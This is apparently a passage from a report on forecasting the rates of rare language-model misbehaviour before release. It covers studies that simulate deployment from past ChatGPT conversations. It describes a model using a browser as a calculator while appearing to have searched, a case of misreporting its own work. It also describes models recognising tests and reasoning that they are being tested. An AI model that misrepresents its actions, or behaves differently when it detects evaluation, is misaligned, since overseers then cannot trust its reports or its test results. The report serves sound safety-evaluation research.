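Suppose the most dangerous queries in the worked example all became ten times as common. A deployment of 100,000 queries would then carry the same risk as a million queries from the old distribution, and the forecast for the worst query would rise from 2.1% to 5.4%. The company could correct its forecast this way if it knew about the change. For a kind of attack that was absent from the test, the elicitation probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

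Some researchers avoid the problem by making claims only about an artificial distribution of prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate random prompts with the help of a separate language model and use a staged method to find those that cause extremely long or repetitive answers. The method needs no access to a model's internals, and they applied it to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. The estimates varied a great deal with the distribution of prompts, and they warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use.

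OpenAI has compared forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with the rates measured after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecast for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour was the share of these replies that showed it.

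The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that no rate would change from the previous model. The worst error was for the behaviour of using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to have done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

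Williams and colleagues then measured how much of the error came from changes in what users asked. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment as well as on the older ones, and the rates never differed by more than a factor of about 2.5. The larger errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how tools worked.

This suggests that past conversations can represent ordinary ChatGPT use fairly well over a few months. It is weaker evidence about very rare failures, which may depend on a few unusual queries, or about attackers who change their methods. The simulation is also too small to find the rarest failures reliably. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 10 million, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it.

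When a model acts over many steps, one task can affect the next. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability for independent tasks drawn from an assumed distribution of use. It notes that tasks are not independent when memory or tools connect them, so the effective sample size may be much smaller than the number of tasks.

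A model may also be able to tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. It could often recognise a test by its format, such as exam-style questions. In tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, 1.2% to 26.8% of cases included written reasoning in which the model mentioned that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

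Signs of a test may change how a model behaves, although recognising a test doesn't necessarily do so. If they do, a larger test gives a more precise estimate only of the model's behaviour when those signs are present. Predicting its behaviour without them requires an assumption about how much they matter. Simulations based on real conversations depend less on this assumption because they contain fewer such signs. On three measures of how often GPT-5.2 recognised or reasoned about testing, the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.
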